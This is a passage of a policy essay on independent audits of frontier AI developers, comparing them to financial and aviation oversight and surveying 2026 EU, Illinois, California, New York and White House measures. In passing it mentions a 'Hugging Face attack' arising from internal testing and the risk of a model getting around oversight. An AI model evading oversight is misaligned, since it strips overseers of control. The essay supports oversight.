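Aviation and information security already work in a similar way. An approved aviation company has to apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. But AI developers sometimes change their products every week, which aircraft makers rarely do. If every small adjustment cancelled the audit, developers and readers would soon ignore the cancellations. Financial auditors can judge whether an error is *material*, or large enough to matter, partly by comparing it with a company's profit. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI, such as how large a gain in hacking ability should void an earlier conclusion. For now, an assessor has to choose and publish its own threshold.

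### Who checks the assessors

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at AAL-2 and above to be accredited, meaning that an outside body has confirmed their competence and independence. No accreditation scheme existed for frontier AI when they wrote, and they recommended creating one.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors, has taken a first step with its AEF-1 standard. Under AEF-1, assessors must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and accept no payment that depends on the result. They must also choose their own methods, measurements and success criteria instead of merely confirming the developer's. The rules are sensible, but assessors wrote them for themselves, and the forum has no obvious way to punish a member that breaks them.

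American accountants worked under a similar arrangement, in which the profession largely supervised itself and the big firms reviewed one another, until the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had hidden debts in partnerships outside its main accounts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Deloitte had just reviewed Andersen's quality controls and passed them when the scandal broke.

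Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The board found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The finding still shows that a lot of poor work can go unnoticed until someone reads the auditor's files.

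Unlike readers of a redacted report, an AI supervisor with the same power could read the full version and the working papers, rerun a few tests and ask why the assessor dropped a question. After an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack, it could also check a sample of the analysis that the investigators left to AI agents.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that having a supervisor is not enough. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for certifying the aircraft, but had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. During development Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing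 admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software. (A jury later acquitted the only one whom prosecutors charged.)

Both problems could easily occur with AI. A developer may strengthen a model or change its tools after the assessor has finished. A government office without enough technical staff will rely on the developer's experts to explain what needs checking. The PCAOB and FAA examples together suggest that a supervisor needs access to the assessors' files and enough expertise of its own to dispute their findings.

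Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation would have several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties, so that expertise in biology would not qualify a firm to sign off on the security of model weights. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings by name, which research on financial audits has linked to better work, and that the non-profit run a public page showing each company's policies, auditor and latest conclusions. Staffing the non-profit would be difficult because it would have to recruit from the same few hundred people as the assessors and, increasingly, the developers.

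### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to require outside checks, but the measures differ in what they require. The table covers the main ones adopted by autumn 2026.

| Measure | Who it covers | What outsiders examine | Who does the work | From when | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models that have signed it | Models, for large-scale ("systemic") risks | Qualified independent evaluators, with two exemptions | Published July 2025, with EU enforcement powers from August 2026 | Summaries of the developer's framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
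| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law and the developer's own safety framework | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | 1 January 2028, then yearly | A summary and the redacted audit report, within 30 days |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that apply for state designation | Nothing compulsory | Designated "independent verification organisations" | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The criteria |
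| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Nothing compulsory for developers | Auditors on a state register | Signed 9 September 2026 | The register |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No outside audit | – | 1 January 2027 | The developer's safety framework |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Left largely open | An outside auditor or evaluator | Signed 29 September 2026 | Unclear |

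Of these, only the EU code calls for outside assessment of a model before release. Illinois requires a periodic audit of the company. The California laws regulate people who offer audits, the New York law relies on the developer's own disclosures, and the Accord is a promise.

Signing the EU code is optional, and Meta declined in 2025. The AI Act behind the code is binding and requires developers of the most capable models to test them, but it doesn't specify whether outsiders must do the testing. Developers that sign the code agree to use independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can do without the independent evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process, or if they searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. If they found nobody, they must allow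 for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exemption is reasonable for a small update, but the developer makes the comparison and may make an error that an outside test would have revealed. The second could become common if assessors remain scarce. Readers of a European model report should therefore check whether the developer used an exemption before looking for the evaluators' results.

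Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. The law otherwise largely follows those of California and New York.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit depends largely on what the developer has written. Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework, explains any material deviation and assesses internal controls in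 detail. Because the Act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

The Act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The framework must cover internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An audit could therefore extend to the kind of internal testing that led to the Hugging Face attack, which is an advantage over a test of one finished product.

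The publication requirement is weaker because the developer may redact trade secrets and security details. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can ask for the audit report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted copy. A bill in the New York State Senate would let officials inspect the unredacted report on request and would make the assessor, not the developer, publish the summary.

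The penalties are small. A developer that failed to arrange an audit would pay at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost about $1 million, so a company could skip its first audit without losing money. Bad publicity is probably a stronger incentive for companies of this size.

The Act requires only a transparency report before or at release. In it, a large developer has to summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it could comply by stating that none were.

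California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The text of one, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what an auditor must show to become an "independent verification organisation". The agency must also write procedures for suspending these organisations for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity. This would be close to the accreditation that Brundage and colleagues recommend. But the law explicitly does not require any developer to hire such an organisation, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

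AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. An earlier version of the bill restricted auditors who had recently worked for the audited company and protected whistleblowers on auditors' staff, according to a summary in LegiList's *AB 1405*.

Audits under the Illinois law begin on the day California's criteria are due, so Illinois developers will probably choose their first auditors before any state has designated any.

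The White House Accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its value depends on whether the six companies publish enough for outsiders to tell if they have kept it.

An earlier executive order comes closer to a check before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the June order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before its release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complains that the framework for these reviews is confidential. If neither the criteria nor the results are public, a reader can't treat a completed review as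 evidence of safety.

Congress may eventually replace some of this. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Illinois law already allows a developer to comply with a federal standard instead of the state's once the state has designated it as equivalent, provided that the federal standard also requires independent audits at least roughly as strict.

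### Objections to mandatory audits

Critics worry that audits will turn into box-ticking, as has already happened with simpler systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' practices meaningfully. The usual reply is to let auditors choose their methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. Illinois partly does this by requiring an assessment of internal controls and recommendations for improvement. But the objection remains strong as long as auditors measure a company against a framework the company wrote. To answer it fully, the law would need to set minimum standards for that framework.

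There may also be too few qualified auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law relies on a profession that does not exist. As a rough calculation, if ten developers each need a yearly audit by ten people for four months, and 30 new models a year each need five people for a month, the work comes to 550 person-months a year, or about 46 people working full-time. The field has perhaps a few hundred people, so the shortage looks manageable.

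However, some of those people are unavailable, and many aren't independent because they have recently worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor with no such ties could hire specialists for narrow technical tasks and disclose their interests. The Illinois law accepts an auditor with experience of contracting technical experts, so an accounting firm could lead an audit with help from AI specialists. But the accountants might sign a report whose most important parts they can't judge, which is another reason for a supervisor to inspect the work.

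Delay is a serious objection only to assessment before release, since an annual audit like the one in Illinois doesn't delay a release. The EU code's figure of about 20 business days is close to the 30 days in the American executive order. A developer can reduce the delay by giving assessors an early checkpoint while it finishes the product, and by having them review slow-changing matters such as security separately. Some delay will remain when the final version differs a lot from the early one. A few weeks' delay seems justified for a model that might help someone build a weapon, but probably not for a small update, which is an argument for an exemption like the EU's.

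False reassurance is harder to prevent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A customer who reads that a company "passed an independent audit" may believe that its models are safe, even if the auditor checked only whether staff followed a procedure. Stating an assurance level, an expiry date and what the auditor did not examine would help people who read the report more than those who see only the advertisement. California requires its agency to state prominently that publishing criteria for auditors is not an endorsement of any AI system. Auditors could go further by requiring clients to quote the assurance level and expiry date whenever they mention the audit.

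A developer might use a favourable audit as a defence after its model has harmed someone. Under California's SB 813, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. That is a sensible compromise, because it gives developers some reason to pay for a good audit without excusing them from blame. The Illinois law leaves more room for this defence. It forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company could cite a favourable audit to show that its statement was reasonable. The same audit could also count against the company if it recorded a deviation that managers then ignored. Developers would therefore get the most protection from a vague report that stated no limits.
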